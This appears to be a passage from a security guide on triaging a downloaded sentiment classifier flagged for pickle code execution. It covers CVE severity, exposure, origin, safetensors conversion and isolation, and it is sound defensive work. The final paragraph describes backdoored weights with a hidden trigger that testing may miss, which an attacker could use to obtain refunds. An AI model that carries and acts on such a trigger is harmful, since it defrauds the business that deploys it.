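In the same survey, 39 of the 53 respondents (74%) said that using a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. This suggests that many people would take a "Safe" label as reassurance, although this question did not cover what they think the label means on a particular file. The respondents were volunteers reached through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

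### Triage of one downloaded model

Suppose a retailer wants to sort customer reviews with lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier that Protect AI's database lists as able to run code through pickle. The retailer's server runs PyTorch 2.5 and stores the password to the customer database. The security team can't decide whether to use the model from a severity score alone, so it considers four things.

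| Factor | What the team finds | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The model has no CVE. PyTorch 2.5 has CVE-2025-32434, with a score of 9.8 | A crafted file could take over the server |
| Exposure | The server would load the model at start-up, with the database password within reach | The worst case is the theft of customer data |
| Known exploitation | Nguyen and colleagues report no attack through this model. The team also looks up the PyTorch flaw in CISA's catalogue | A listing would make the upgrade urgent. A missing entry would be weak reassurance |
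| Origin | More than 655,000 downloads, but no way to check how the publisher trained it | The model is popular, but nobody has necessarily examined it |

Most flagged files turn out to be harmless, so the team shouldn't conclude that this one is malicious. It first finds out which file caused the warning. Kellas and colleagues note that some fine-tuned models come with an extra pickle file of training settings, which an application doesn't need. If that is the flagged file, and the weights are also available as safetensors, the server never has to open a pickle.

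If the weights exist only as a pickle, the team upgrades PyTorch and loads the file with the restriction on, using a separate machine that holds no passwords. It saves the weights as safetensors and copies only the safetensors file, the configuration and the tokenizer to the server. It then records the exact version, the hashes of the old and new files, and the service that uses them. The classifier runs in a container without the database password, because it only needs to receive text and return a label.

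If the team moved the classifier into the empty container but kept PyTorch 2.5 for another month, the CVSS score would be a poor guide. Rating all three impacts as low would reduce the score only from 9.8 to 7.3, which is still rated high, because the values for attack vector and user interaction would stay the same. A rule to fix everything above 7.0 first would give this container the same priority as a server full of customer data.

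None of these steps deals with a backdoor in the weights. The team can test the classifier on a few hundred reviews whose ratings it knows, which would catch a generally bad model but probably not one with a hidden trigger. The retailer can accept that risk for sorting reviews, because the likely harm is a misfiled review. If the same classifier decided which complaints received an automatic refund, anyone who knew the trigger could use it to get refunds. In that case, the retailer should have a person approve the refunds or choose a model whose training it can trace.
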